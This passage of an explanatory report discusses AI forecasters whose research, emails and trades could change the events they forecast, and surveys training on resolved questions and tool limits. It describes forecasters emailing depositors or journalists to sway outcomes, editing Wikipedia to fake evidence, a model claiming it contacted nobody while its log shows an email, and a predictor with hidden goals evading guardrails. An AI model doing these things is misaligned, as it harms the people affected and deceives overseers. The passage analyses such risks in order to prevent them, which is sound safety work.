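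None of this shows that moving a price changes the event. The Manifold experiment allows a very rough test, because 46 of the markets had resolved after 60 days. In those markets, the final price was 8.6 points higher in the Yes group than in the No group, but the standard error was 18.3 points, so the result is compatible with a large effect in either direction or none. Even the full experiment, with about 270 markets in each group, was too small to reliably detect a shift in the event's chance from 50% to 60%.

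### When the question is about a price

An order on the headset contract can affect the launch only if somebody reacts to it. But if the question is whether the contract will trade above 55 cents at noon, the order itself can determine the answer. A forecaster that buys at 11:59 to find out how many sellers there are might push the price to 60 cents and change the answer from No to Yes.

Many event contracts settle on the price of something else, such as a stock index, a currency or a cryptocurrency. Buying a contract on bitcoin doesn't involve buying bitcoin, so it doesn't directly move the price that decides the outcome. To move that price directly, a forecaster would have to trade the underlying asset. Its order would be far too small to affect a stock index, but it might affect the price of a crypto token that few people trade.

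Markets can reduce the problem by settling contracts on an average price. *Polymarket ajuste la résolution des marchés de crypto-monnaies pour contrer la manipulation* (Carter, 2026) reports that Polymarket is moving its contracts on seven cryptocurrencies to a time-weighted average price to make manipulation harder. Suppose a contract pays out if a token is above $1.00 at noon, and the token trades at $0.99 until an order pushes it to $1.02 for the last minute. The contract pays out if it settles on the final price, but not if it settles on the average over the last hour, which is only $0.9905. To change that result, the buyer would have to hold the price at $1.02 for more than 20 minutes.

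### Bettors who interfere with the resolution source

A bettor can also change the outcome of a contract by interfering with the instrument or report that decides it. In April 2026, Polymarket used a weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport to settle its contracts on the day's highest temperature in Paris. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026) report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that the station's reading jumped to 22°C on the evening of April 6, after an afternoon that averaged 18°C, and that one user won $14,000.

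The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reports that the temperature reading jumped again on April 15, from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, as the evening was cooling, and that humidity fell abruptly. One trader made more than $21,000. Bets on the two days totaled about $1.4 million, and each day's total was more than twice the usual amount bet on Paris temperatures that month.

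Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with a data system. Nobody had confirmed the cause when Kennedy and colleagues wrote about the case, though members of a weather forum speculated that someone had used a battery-powered hairdryer. On April 19, Polymarket switched to readings from another airport, Le Bourget. In July, France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket, as Mamudi (2026) reports in *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*.

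If someone did heat the sensor, they changed the result of the contract without making Paris warmer. A forecast of 18°C for that evening would then have scored badly, even though most people would regard it as correct. Other uses of the readings included running the airport safely and settling insurance policies that pay out at certain temperatures.

News reports can also be resolution sources. The Straits Times mentions an Israeli journalist who said Polymarket users had pressured him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem. An AI forecaster that can send email could ask a journalist to correct a report, and might do so only when the correction would improve its score or make its contracts pay out.

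### When other people act on a trade

Suppose the headset contract falls from 50 to 30 cents because a forecaster sold some. A manager at the company notices, assumes that an employee has leaked bad news, and checks the schedule. The sale could have much the same effect as an email from the forecaster asking about a delay, except that the manager can't ask the seller why they sold.

People copy unusual trades. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, August 2026) describes an analysis by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a non-profit research group. The group looked for Polymarket accounts that had bet at least $2,500 on outcomes with a market probability of 35% or less, often when the account was new. It found 152 such accounts that had bet on military events, with an average win rate of 97.2% and total winnings of $8 million.

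That win rate is hard to explain by luck, but if the group selected accounts partly because they won, it exaggerates how well-informed these traders were. One account bet on American military action against Iran hours before the bombing began, and two other traders copied it with bets of $200,000 and $100,000. The group warns that trades like these can expose military secrets. There is no evidence that anyone changed an attack or a defence in response, but a government that saw the price rise might have had several hours to prepare.

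An AI forecaster working from public information has no military secrets to reveal, but other traders don't know that. If the forecaster makes a large bet from a new account to see how the market responds, traders may conclude that the buyer has inside information, copy the bet and push the price further. A government watching the market might then prepare for an attack that nobody had planned.

### What AI traders have done with real money

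*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the best-documented trial of language models on prediction markets, gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received the latest prices and a record of its positions, and it could search the web, take notes and trade. The models made 2,916 trades, and all six models lost money, between 16.0% and 30.8% of their starting balance. From February 9, they also traded on Polymarket, where they lost an average of 1.1%. The trial did not measure how the models' trades affected prices.

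Zhang and colleagues write that the models' decisions "cannot materially influence market prices" because their positions are small relative to the market. They give no measurements to support this. They also report that the exchange often refused the models' orders because nobody was willing to trade at the models' price, which suggests that some markets had few contracts on offer.

A model could put up to 15% of its account into one market, or $1,500 at the start. An order of that size might have no visible effect in a busy market, but it would move the price from 50% to 89% in a market that used Hanson's rule with b = 1,000. Kalshi doesn't use that rule, but the comparison shows why it is hard to judge price impact from the size of an account without figures for each market's order book.

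The models placed these orders to make a profit, not to learn how others would respond. Each model got new prices in its next round, which its own earlier orders or those of the other five models could have moved. The orders probably had a negligible effect on events, because buying a contract doesn't change the weather, and weather markets made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions.

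A larger real-money trial used crypto tokens instead of event contracts. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 accounts, all using the same language model, that traded 12 tokens for 21 days in February and March 2026. The study focuses on how users' settings, the prompts and the trading software affect the agents' behavior. With so many copies of one model trading so few tokens, each agent could easily have mistaken the others' orders for independent opinions.

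Simulations suggest this is not always harmful. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices followed an asset's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The simulation also has a setting for how strongly orders move the price, so the same orders have a larger effect in a thinner market. Tests that replay recorded order books, such as *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), can't measure price impact this way because the recorded traders never respond to the model.

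Companies are now selling AI trading to the public. *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that a growing number of amateur investors use AI agents to trade shares, crypto and event contracts, mostly without making much money. In September 2026, the investing app Public began letting its customers' agents trade Kalshi contracts. A customer describes a strategy, the AI turns it into fixed rules, and the customer approves the rules before they run (Grigera Naón, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*, 2026).

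Under these rules, the agent can't decide on its own to place an order just to see what happens. But a rule can make it buy when the odds change, whatever the cause. Suppose many customers have approved a rule to buy the headset contract if its price goes above 60 cents. A forecaster's order that lifts the price from 58 to 61 cents would set off all those purchases. The forecaster would then see the price keep rising and could take this as confirmation that the headset will launch on time.

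## Training and testing on events that have already happened

If developers train and test an AI forecaster only on resolved questions, it can't gain anything by influencing the outcome. It can't move the price of a contract that paid out last year, or persuade a company to meet a launch date that has already passed. The developers give it a question and a cutoff date, let it research as if the event hadn't happened yet, and immediately score its forecast against the recorded answer.

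### Why only information can improve the score

In the bank example, the email to depositors improved the forecaster's expected Brier score by 0.12, of which 0.09 came from making a run more likely. Suppose instead that the question is about a week last March, and the developer's records show that there was no run. Nothing the forecaster does today can change what happened that week, so P(y | do(r)) = P(y) for every research action r. The influence part of the gain is therefore zero, leaving only the information part.

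However, the forecaster still acts in the present. If it uses the live web to research whether last year's headset launched on time, real servers receive its requests. If it emailed the press office about that launch, the email might affect this year's headset. The score would reflect neither effect. Using resolved questions removes the reward for influencing events, but the forecaster's research can still change other events unless the developer also cuts it off from real servers and people.

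A forecaster can also cheat on resolved questions by reading what happened. Leakage is information from after an event that reaches a forecaster being tested as if the event were still to come. Developers designed their training and test set-ups mainly to prevent leakage, and any protection against research effects is a by-product.

### Searching the live web with a date filter

The simplest set-up uses an ordinary search engine and tells it to return only pages from before the cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. For each question, a model wrote 10 to 20 queries, and the researchers collected about 100 pages from Google and about 90 from DuckDuckGo, with the date filter set to the day the question opened. Another model then graded how much each page revealed.

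Google returned at least one page with major information from after the cutoff for 71% of the questions, and at least one page that gave the answer outright for 41%. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

Many pages had changed since the date that the filter relied on. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the filter let through a database of missile tests that first went online in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. On the page of a 2016 article, a list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an answer by what it leaves out. One timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without a war, which showed that none had started by 2024.

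El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 of the questions using different sets of pages. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with leak-free pages and 0.108 with pages that contained major leaks. They chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, so the average effect across all questions would be smaller. The same model graded the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages in the same way both times.

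Even so, the drop of 0.134 is about fifteen times the full gain from adaptive search in the benchmark test by Alur and colleagues. A forecaster trained with leaky search would get far more reward from finding recently updated pages than from researching well. The result also casts some doubt on tests that rely on a date filter, including the TimeSeek study of Kalshi markets.

Because of leakage, El Lahib and colleagues recommend stronger safeguards or a switch to frozen, time-stamped copies of web pages. A date filter doesn't prevent research effects either, and their audit fetched more than 73,000 pages from real websites.

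One stronger safeguard is to have another model read each page before the forecaster sees it. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, did this for part of a test with 287 questions, all set on July 1, 2026. Their reviewer model, which isn't given the question or the answer, withholds any page that contains later information or whose date is unclear. The filter in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) is given the answer, and according to Wang and colleagues, it once withheld a legitimate forecast of award nominations because the forecast had turned out to be right.

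When the forecasters used only screened web search, the reviewer withheld 16% of 302,561 pages. But the software had to fetch each page before the reviewer could read it, so screening doesn't reduce the number of requests that reach real websites.

### Stored pages and replayable archives

A frozen archive is a set of pages saved before the event, which a forecaster searches instead of the live web. FutureSearch built one of the best-known examples, Bench to the Future, by collecting pages before each question resolved. El Lahib and colleagues explain that when the forecaster searches, a live Google search ranks the results and the system drops every page that isn't in its store. The forecaster therefore sends no page requests to the original websites, but Google still receives its queries. As FutureSearch acknowledges, the ranking can also leak information about the outcome, because later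 events may have pushed a page to the top.

For the second version of that benchmark, a crawler collects pages for each question while the question is still open. If a question were about page views, the crawler's visits could add to the count. But the model later trained or tested on those pages doesn't choose the visits or gain anything from them.

*Forecast-Dojo* has 1,568 resolved Polymarket events and 18.8 million news articles, so it doesn't need a live search engine. The articles come from CC-News, a continuous crawl of news sites that didn't depend on the questions. The forecaster has tools to search for articles dated on or before the forecast date, read their full text, and run code that it writes. The environment hides the outcome until the forecaster has given its probabilities. The environment can then reset the event and run it again with another model, or move on to a later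 date, when more articles are available.

These tools lowered the Brier score of all 12 models tested. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved from 0.650 to 0.554, while the market's historical prices scored 0.498. These numbers are higher than usual because most of the events have more than two possible outcomes and the score adds up the errors for all of them. Some leakage is still possible because the archive dates most articles by the pages' own metadata, which can be wrong.

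A forecaster that can run code might also use it to reach the internet. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays news day by day, prevents this by disabling web search and commands such as curl, which fetches web pages. It also blocks access to all files except those in the model's workspace and the articles published so far in the replay.

| Set-up | Where queries go | Where pages come from | How leakage can happen |
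|---|---|---|---|
| Date-filtered live search | Search engine | Live websites | Pages change after the cutoff |
| Live search with a reviewer, as in Wang and colleagues | Search engine | Live websites | The reviewer misjudges a page |
| Stored pages with live ranking, as in Bench to the Future | Search engine | Stored copies | Later events affect the ranking |
| Replayable archive, as in *Forecast-Dojo* | The archive | Stored copies | Articles have the wrong date |

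*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* criticizes frozen pages for restricting what a forecaster can do with its tools. That restriction is desirable if the aim is to keep the forecaster's research from affecting events, but the forecaster may miss evidence that nobody stored.

Wang and colleagues tested eight models with a frozen archive, screened web search, both or neither. GPT-6 Astra's results convert to Brier scores of about 0.209 without research, 0.180 with the archive alone and 0.173 with both. Across the eight models, the archive alone provided about four-fifths of the benefit of using both, and no single model's results differed clearly between the two. Adding web search to the archive helped most on questions about technology, health and culture, where the best evidence is often on a company's or regulator's website.

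### Training a forecaster to search

Developers can also use resolved questions for training. Some earlier systems did the research before training began and pasted the results into the prompt, so training could improve the forecast but not the choice of searches. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, to choose its searches as well as make forecasts, using 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions.

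The model could make up to three web searches per attempt, read pages, look up dated versions of Wikipedia articles and request economic data that stopped at the cutoff. It then gave a probability p and earned a reward of 1 − (p − y)², or 0.55 if it gave no answer. It attempted each question eight times. The training algorithm compared the rewards and made the choices in the attempts with higher rewards more likely, including what to search for and when to stop. The outcome was the same in all eight attempts, so no attempt could earn a higher reward by changing it.

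Filters removed prediction-market sites and pages with later information, but the searches used the live web. The run involved almost 17,000 attempts, which at two searches each would be about 34,000 real queries about events that were already over.

After training, the model made 2.25 searches per attempt, down from 3.8 (the higher figure includes attempts to search beyond the limit). On 265 later questions it scored 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 and between 0.273 and 0.286 for three other leading models. A gap of 0.002 on 265 questions could easily be chance, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The questions were hard, because Afifi and colleagues kept only those with a market price between 10% and 90%, but the market price itself scored 0.189. Training helped calibration more, reducing the average gap between the model's probabilities and how often the events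 happened from 0.185 to 0.128. The model also answered almost every question, compared with 79% before training.

A developer who worries about research effects would welcome the drop in searches, but it may not carry over to live use. Afifi and colleagues found that the trained model was less likely to repeat a search after getting empty or filtered results. In one of their examples, the filter rejected both pages the model tried to open. The model may have learned partly that more searching is pointless when a filter blocks so much, and an open question would have no such filter.

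Other training has instead increased the number of requests. In a *Forecast-Dojo* experiment, a smaller model learned to imitate a larger one's research on past events. Its tool calls rose from 1.4 to 3.7 per forecast, and its Brier score improved from 0.924 to 0.749. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the models that read more pages tended to benefit more from research (ρ = 0.83). Rewarding accuracy could therefore easily lead to more requests.

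### What the forecaster doesn't learn

Training on past events does not teach a forecaster to prefer or avoid research that changes the outcome, because its research cannot affect events that have already happened.

Suppose a developer wants the forecaster to learn when to email a company. The real press office can't answer questions about last year's launch without giving away the result, so the developer writes a simulator that replies as the press office might have before the deadline. With the probabilities from the earlier headset example, these replies improve the expected Brier score by about 0.012, so the forecaster learns to send the email.

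That lesson is correct in training, where the email only provides information. With a real company, the same email may make the product manager check the schedule or commit the company to the date. The forecaster would send the email for the 0.012, and any effect on the launch would be accidental. It would also tend to leave that effect out of its forecast, because its emails didn't affect any of the launches it trained on.

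The forecaster may still know from ordinary text that enquiries can affect companies. A frozen archive might contain a story about a firm that changed its plans after a journalist called. But training on past events doesn't reward the forecaster for using that knowledge when it decides whether to send its own emails.

### Training that ignores the consequences of deployment

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make a general argument for this kind of training in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They propose training a predictor on a fixed set of data, without rewarding, penalizing or selecting any version of it because of what happens, or what anyone expects to happen, when people use its answers. They call such training consequence-invariant. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, but it isn't rewarded for causing them.

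The formal definition of consequence-invariant training uses symmetry. Let σ be any rearrangement of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, and let σQ be the predictor Q with its answers rearranged in the same way. If ν(Q′ | Q) is the probability that a training step turns Q into Q′, then training is consequence-invariant when ν(σQ′ | σQ) = ν(Q′ | Q) for every such σ. Training that meets this condition can't favour one future over an equally likely rearrangement of it.

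In one example from Bengio and colleagues, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast affects which way it moves. Swapping up and down leaves all the prior probabilities unchanged. If a predictor with this symmetry pulls the number towards +5 when it is positive, it must pull it towards −5 when it is negative, so it can't steer the number to +5 from every position. It could still steer the number to zero, because the swap leaves zero unchanged. They note that the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, but they don't analyse how many there are.

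They allow the predictor to benefit from tools, but only if the tool use:

- reduces the error in its answer to the current question
- reaches the predictor solely as information to take into account
- does not train the predictor to steer the world through its calls

Separate code, which people can inspect, would make the calls. If a learned component chooses the calls, it should be judged by the predictor's accuracy on the training objective, not by any effect on the world. Bengio and colleagues add that training the predictor on its own live interactions, with feedback from the results of those interactions, would bring back the pressure they want to exclude.

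These conditions limit what the predictor learns from its tools, but they don't prevent its research from changing events. The email to depositors could satisfy all three if nobody trained on the result, because it would improve the forecast and the replies would be used only as information. It would still frighten the depositors. To stop the email, the developer would need a further safeguard, such as the guardrail in the same proposal, which estimates the harm from an action and blocks it if the risk is too high. The predictor would also have to treat the email as an intervention, as the proposal already requires for published predictions.

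Training on resolved questions fits the argument fairly well, because the answers are fixed before the research begins. But a developer could still reward influence on events without noticing. Suppose they train five versions of a forecaster on an archive, enter all five in a live tournament and keep the one with the best score. If that version did well partly because its messages made events more predictable, the developer would be selecting it partly for its influence. Bengio and colleagues rule out choosing between versions by the errors they make after deployment.

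### A forecaster trained on open questions

At least one published system trains forecasters with live search on events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects questions from 72 websites each day and keeps 500. At 8 p.m., a model researches and forecasts events due to resolve the next day, and it has to search the web at least once per attempt. At 8:30 p.m. the next day, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates a reward of −(p − y)² for each forecast, where p is the predicted probability and y is the outcome, and updates the model. The system discarded about a third of the questions because their answers weren't available by then.

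Han and colleagues trained three small open models in this way for eight days. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved. Each model made four attempts at each question, so together they must have made at least 48,000 searches about unresolved events. An advantage of this method is that the answers can't leak, because nobody knows them yet.

Those searches almost certainly had no effect on the events. A typical question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F, and the models could only search Google through a commercial service. The researchers discuss two limitations, access to market prices and the loss of questions with late answers. They don't discuss whether searches might change an outcome, which is reasonable given these tools.

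If somebody added email to the model's tools, training could reward the model for changing the events it forecasts. The training algorithm compares the four attempts at each question. Suppose that one attempt emails the bank's depositors, raises the chance of a run from 50% to 80% and forecasts 80%, while the other three, unaware of the email, forecast 50%. The sender's expected Brier score is 0.16 and the others' is 0.25 (lower is better), even before any replies arrive. Training would therefore make the model more likely to send such emails. Once all four attempts routinely sent them, none would have an advantage and training would stop reinforcing the habit, but the model would already have it. OpenAI gave a related warning about reinforcement learning when it described WebGPT.

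Developers can also train on live research without rewarding accuracy. Han and colleagues describe Echo, a system from UniPat AI whose models research open questions and earn rewards for how well their process meets a set of criteria. Influencing an outcome doesn't raise this reward unless the criteria happen to favour the actions that influence it. Private companies may train forecasters on live outcomes without saying so.

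### Whether safe training carries over to live tools

A model trained on past events might still act differently once its tools are live. For example, training could accidentally produce a network that has its own goal, such as making events predictable, and acts on it only when it has a chance to succeed. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions to get past the guardrail. They argue that these predictors are very rare among predictors with the same level of error, and that consequence-invariant training does not directly favour them. They bound the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor at C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of error before training and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

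If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, for example, the probability would be at most one in a million. But nobody has measured either number for a real forecaster. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small but admit that consequence-invariance is difficult to verify from a system's behaviour.

Even if the bound holds, it covers only harms that need many coordinated errors or very large errors. Bengio and colleagues exclude uncoordinated honest mistakes from their guarantee. But research can cause harm in simpler ways. One email from a forecaster that has no hidden goal, and has never seen an email change anything, could start a run on a small bank.

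Current forecasters are also built on models that have already been through other training. Afifi and colleagues and *Forecast-Dojo* both started with general-purpose Qwen models. If the earlier training rewarded a model for getting things done with live tools, training it on a few thousand questions about past events might not remove the habit. The argument for consequence-invariant training applies to all the training that produces the predictor, not just the last stage.

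Neither project gave its trained model a way to contact people, so their results can't show whether the models would use one. A developer could find out by giving a model an email tool while it forecasts open questions and secretly holding back every message. Any emails the model wrote to depositors, for example, would then reach only the developer.

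## Limits on live research

Training a forecaster on past events doesn't restrict what it can do once it has live tools. A developer who wants it to use current information without changing events has to limit those tools. AI companies already offer several such limits, mostly to protect private data and to stop agents from obeying malicious instructions hidden in web pages. Some of these limits also reduce the effect of a forecaster's research on events.

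### WebGPT's ten commands

OpenAI built an early version of these limits into WebGPT in 2021. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues explain in *WebGPT* that the model could act only by writing one of ten commands. One sent a query to Microsoft's Bing search engine, and another followed a link on the current page. The rest moved around a page, saved quotations or ended browsing. The software ignored anything else the model wrote.

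WebGPT browsed the live web both during training and in use. A reward model, trained on people's preferences, scored each answer together with the passages it cited. Nakano and colleagues point out that if the model could fill in forms, it could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its answer. Even if no human demonstrator had done this, the model might do it by chance, and reinforcement learning would then probably reinforce the behavior.

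A forecaster could learn the same trick for a different reward. If a Wikipedia list determines how a question resolves, editing the list could change the outcome as well as the evidence.

Nakano and colleagues considered the risk from WebGPT's side effects very low, because the model could only send queries and follow existing links. A sufficiently capable system might get around that limit, but they thought WebGPT was far from capable enough. In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that even queries and links "can have side-effects", and that the risks increase with a model's capability.

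Nakano and colleagues therefore wanted developers to meet a higher burden of proof before giving more capable models web access, even in training. They also suggested tripwire tests to give early warning of a model exploiting its access. For a forecaster, a tripwire could be a fake contact form that alerts the developer if the model fills it in.

The best version of WebGPT didn't use reinforcement learning. It made 64 attempts at each question and kept the answer that the reward model ranked highest. This method could still select an answer that relied on an edit the model had made to a web page, but it wouldn't make the model more likely to edit pages in future. It also increased the amount of live research, because each attempt could use up to 100 commands, or 6,400 per question.

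In a forum debate about WebGPT, one critic called reinforcement learning on the internet roughly the worst direction for AI, partly because actions there can have so many permanent side effects. A defender replied that an AI capable of serious harm could probably cause it without web access, and that developers would do better to give a slightly less capable model more freedom. That reply is about an AI trying to cause harm. A forecaster could accidentally frighten a bank's depositors with an email without being very capable, and taking away its email tool would prevent this.

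### Stored pages instead of live requests

A developer can let a forecaster search today's news without contacting the sites that published it. OpenAI's *Web search*, part of its 2026 developer documentation, lists three modes. "Live" reaches the current internet, "cached" searches only saved pages, and "disabled" turns search off. The search tool uses live mode by default.

Limiting an AI's live research is not a new idea. *ChatGPT couldn't access the internet* (Willison, 2023) quotes a Microsoft executive who confirmed that Bing's chatbot read the latest snapshot in the search index and made "No live HTTP requests".

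If the 50 bots in the Wikipedia example read a stored copy, they add nothing to the article's 3,000 views. The headset company gets no sign that anyone is checking its launch date, but the search provider still receives the queries. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a similar setting for organisations that reduces the chance of a query reaching an outside search company. The setting doesn't automatically switch off connected apps, so a forecaster with offline search and a connected email account might still be able to email the press office.

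Offline search can't open a page that OpenAI hasn't stored. Small sites, new pages, and pages that need a login or depend on scripts are the most likely to be missing. OpenAI doesn't promise to refresh a page by any particular time, and the results may not show when OpenAI saved the page. A forecaster might therefore read that the headset will launch on March 31 without knowing that its maker has since announced a delay.

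Wang and colleagues found that a frozen archive alone gave about four-fifths of the benefit of the archive and web search together, which is the best available estimate of how much a forecaster loses without live search. The loss would probably be larger just before a question closes, when Lee and colleagues found that search helped most.

A developer also has to check that a cache replaces live requests. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a tool that caches results to avoid repeated requests, but Anthropic manages the cache automatically and may change how it works. Anthropic has since added a setting that controls the use of the cache. OpenAI's control over live access isn't supported by the older search tool that OpenAI still offers for existing software.

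### Lists of permitted sites

If a forecaster needs live pages, the developer can restrict which sites it opens. OpenAI accepts a list of up to 100 permitted sites. Anthropic accepts a list of either permitted or blocked sites, and each entry can cover a whole site or part of one. For the headset question, a developer might permit large news sites, where a few extra requests make no difference, and block the company's own site.

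To set these limits well, the developer must work out for each question which sites keep a relevant counter and which have staff who might react to the research. These sites often have the best evidence, as they did in the test by Wang and colleagues.

A list of sites also doesn't distinguish between reading a site and acting on it. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a ready-made list for its coding agent, Codex, of sites that programmers commonly need, including GitHub and PyPI, a library of Python software. A forecaster could use GitHub to read a project's code, but with an account it could also message the project's maintainers. It could also add to a package's download count by installing it from PyPI.

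Anthropic also lets Claude, its AI model, open a web address only if the address has already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message or in search results. The rule is meant to stop an attacker from tricking Claude into putting private data in a web address, where the site's owner could read it. It also stops a forecaster from voting in an online poll by opening an address it made up. But if the poll's page contains a voting link, the forecaster can still follow it, as WebGPT could have.

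The developer can cap how many pages the model fetches per request, but Anthropic sets no cap by default. For the Wikipedia question, a cap of one view per bot per day would reduce the extra views from 2,000 to 500. That would still raise the usual total by 17%, enough to pass the 10% threshold in most cases. A cap on each bot therefore can't prevent many bots together from distorting a small count.

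### No forms or accounts

A stricter limit lets a forecaster read pages but not submit anything. Codex's online version has no internet access by default while the agent is working. According to OpenAI, a developer who turns access on can restrict the agent to three types of request: GET, HEAD (which asks for information about a page without its contents) and OPTIONS (which asks what requests the server accepts). This restriction blocks POST requests, which most contact forms, purchases and orders to an exchange require.

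Some GET requests also change things, as the commenter on WebGPT objected. The filter may not cover an email tool that runs on a different computer from the agent. It also starts only after set-up, so the scripts that prepare the agent's machine have full internet access and could add to a package's download count before the agent has done anything.

The loss of accuracy depends on where the evidence is. News articles rarely require a form, but some public databases accept searches only through one. A forecaster without accounts can't read articles behind a login. Anthropic's fetch tool also can't read pages that JavaScript builds in the browser. The same limitation probably prevents scripts from reporting the tool's visits to analytics companies and advertisers.

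### Labels that describe what a tool does

Developers can also label each tool with its side effects, so that software can stop and ask the user when necessary. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting AI models to tools, has four such labels: whether a tool changes anything, whether the change is destructive, whether it is safe to repeat the call, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. Software might use these labels to run read-only tools automatically and show a warning before destructive ones. If a tool has no labels, the software is supposed to assume the worst.

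These labels are only hints. A tool's maker can label it read-only even if it deletes files, and many makers add no labels. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers advise developers who need a guarantee to use network controls or sandboxing, which runs the agent in a closed environment.

Even an accurate "read-only" label can mislead a forecaster, because it doesn't account for the question being forecast. Opening a web page is read-only for a question about interest rates, but it changes the answer to a question about that page's views. The maintainers similarly say that a tool that searches a user's email is more dangerous if the agent also has a tool that can send data to strangers.

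Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, use more detailed labels. Each tool has one of four effects:

- pure: it only calculates something from what it receives
- read: it looks at information without changing it
- write: it makes a change that someone can correct later
- destructive: it makes a change that nobody can take back

Sending an email counts as destructive because it can't be undone once the recipient has read it. Paying for an order also counts as destructive. The agent has to propose such an action and wait for the user to confirm it.

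Their tools also list exactly what each call reads and writes. A developer could adapt this to forecasting by recording that a page request changes the page's view count. Software could then block the request if a question resolves on that count. Email would be much harder to handle, because someone would have to list every event that the recipient might influence.

The labels also have to reach whatever makes the decision, and Kovalenko and Redchych found that the labels often never reached the model. Before training, their base model deleted things or sent messages without asking for confirmation 94 times in the main test. Training raised a small model's success rate on these tasks from 53% to 99%. But a model that never saw the labels learned to ask for confirmation based on the tools' names, and did so much less often with unfamiliar tools. These were small models in a simulated office,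 so the leading models may do better.

### Why instructions are weaker than missing tools

The easiest limit to add is a sentence in the prompt telling the forecaster not to contact anyone. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested such warnings on six small open models, which were given harmful requests and a tool for opening a relevant web page. The tests used a safety warning, a tool description that discouraged unsafe use, and both together. These reduced the share of harmful requests that led to a tool call by an average of 14.2 percentage points. With both, the models still called the tool for between 6% and 72% of the requests.

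The model also wrote a refusal in about a third of the harmful calls, so a developer who read only its answer could have concluded that it had done nothing. Similarly, an AI forecaster could write a reasoned forecast and say it contacted nobody, even though its log includes an email it sent to the press office.

A forecaster's enquiry about a headset isn't a harmful request of this kind, and a larger model might follow the instruction more reliably. But an instruction works only if the model follows it, and a forecaster with no email tool, browser or way to run code can't send the email even if it ignores the instruction.

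### Human approval and tournament rules

A developer who thinks messages are worth their risks can have a person approve each one. That person would probably see the risk in an email asking two hundred depositors whether they plan to withdraw their money. The enquiry to the headset company looks much more harmless. To judge it, the approver has to know what the forecaster is forecasting and what the recipient might do after reading it.

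Approval also takes time. If a system forecasts 1,000 questions a day and drafts two emails for each, a person who spends one minute on each email needs more than 33 hours to check one day's drafts. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxing.

In a forecasting tournament, having a person approve a bot's emails might break the rules. Metaculus requires "No human in the loop" in its 2026 bot tournaments. Its earlier, more detailed rules prohibit owners from letting their forecasts influence the bot's, and from previewing the bot's forecasts and then adjusting the bot. A person who approves one email and rejects another affects what the bot learns. The rules don't cover this case, but a developer could avoid the problem with a program that rejects every email.

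Metaculus also requires bot makers to share their code or a description of how the bot works, and to let staff inspect the code. An inspector could find an email tool in the code, but would need the bot's log to see whether the bot had sent any emails.

The general competition rules let Metaculus remove an entrant who has cheated or who poses a risk to the site or its users. They don't specifically ban influencing the events being forecast, although entrants must also obey the site's terms of use. A ban would be hard to enforce because Metaculus sees the forecast but not the research behind it.

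Some tournaments exclude bots completely, as Metaculus (2025) did in a student contest run with the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. Excluding bots doesn't stop AI research on the events, because Metaculus's general rules let people use AI tools to help with their own forecasts, and anyone can run a forecasting bot on the same question without entering the contest.

### Simulated and size-limited trading

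Financial markets already have rules about influencing outcomes. American law requires a registered exchange to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, and Kalshi bars people who can influence an event from trading on it. Kalshi's rule is easiest to apply to someone with a known role, such as a candidate in an election or an employee of the headset company. It is harder to apply to an AI forecaster, which may have no influence over the launch until it emails the press office, because the exchange doesn't see the email.

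The simplest limit on trading is to simulate it. The forecaster reads real prices, and a program records what its orders would have earned without sending them to the exchange. Because the orders are never sent, they can't move the price or alert anyone. But the forecaster also can't learn how other traders would have responded, which is why it would have placed an order as research.

A forecaster that can't trade probably loses little information. The forecaster that Alur and colleagues tested benefited from seeing the market price, which it could do without trading. Nobody has measured how much more it would learn from placing an order.

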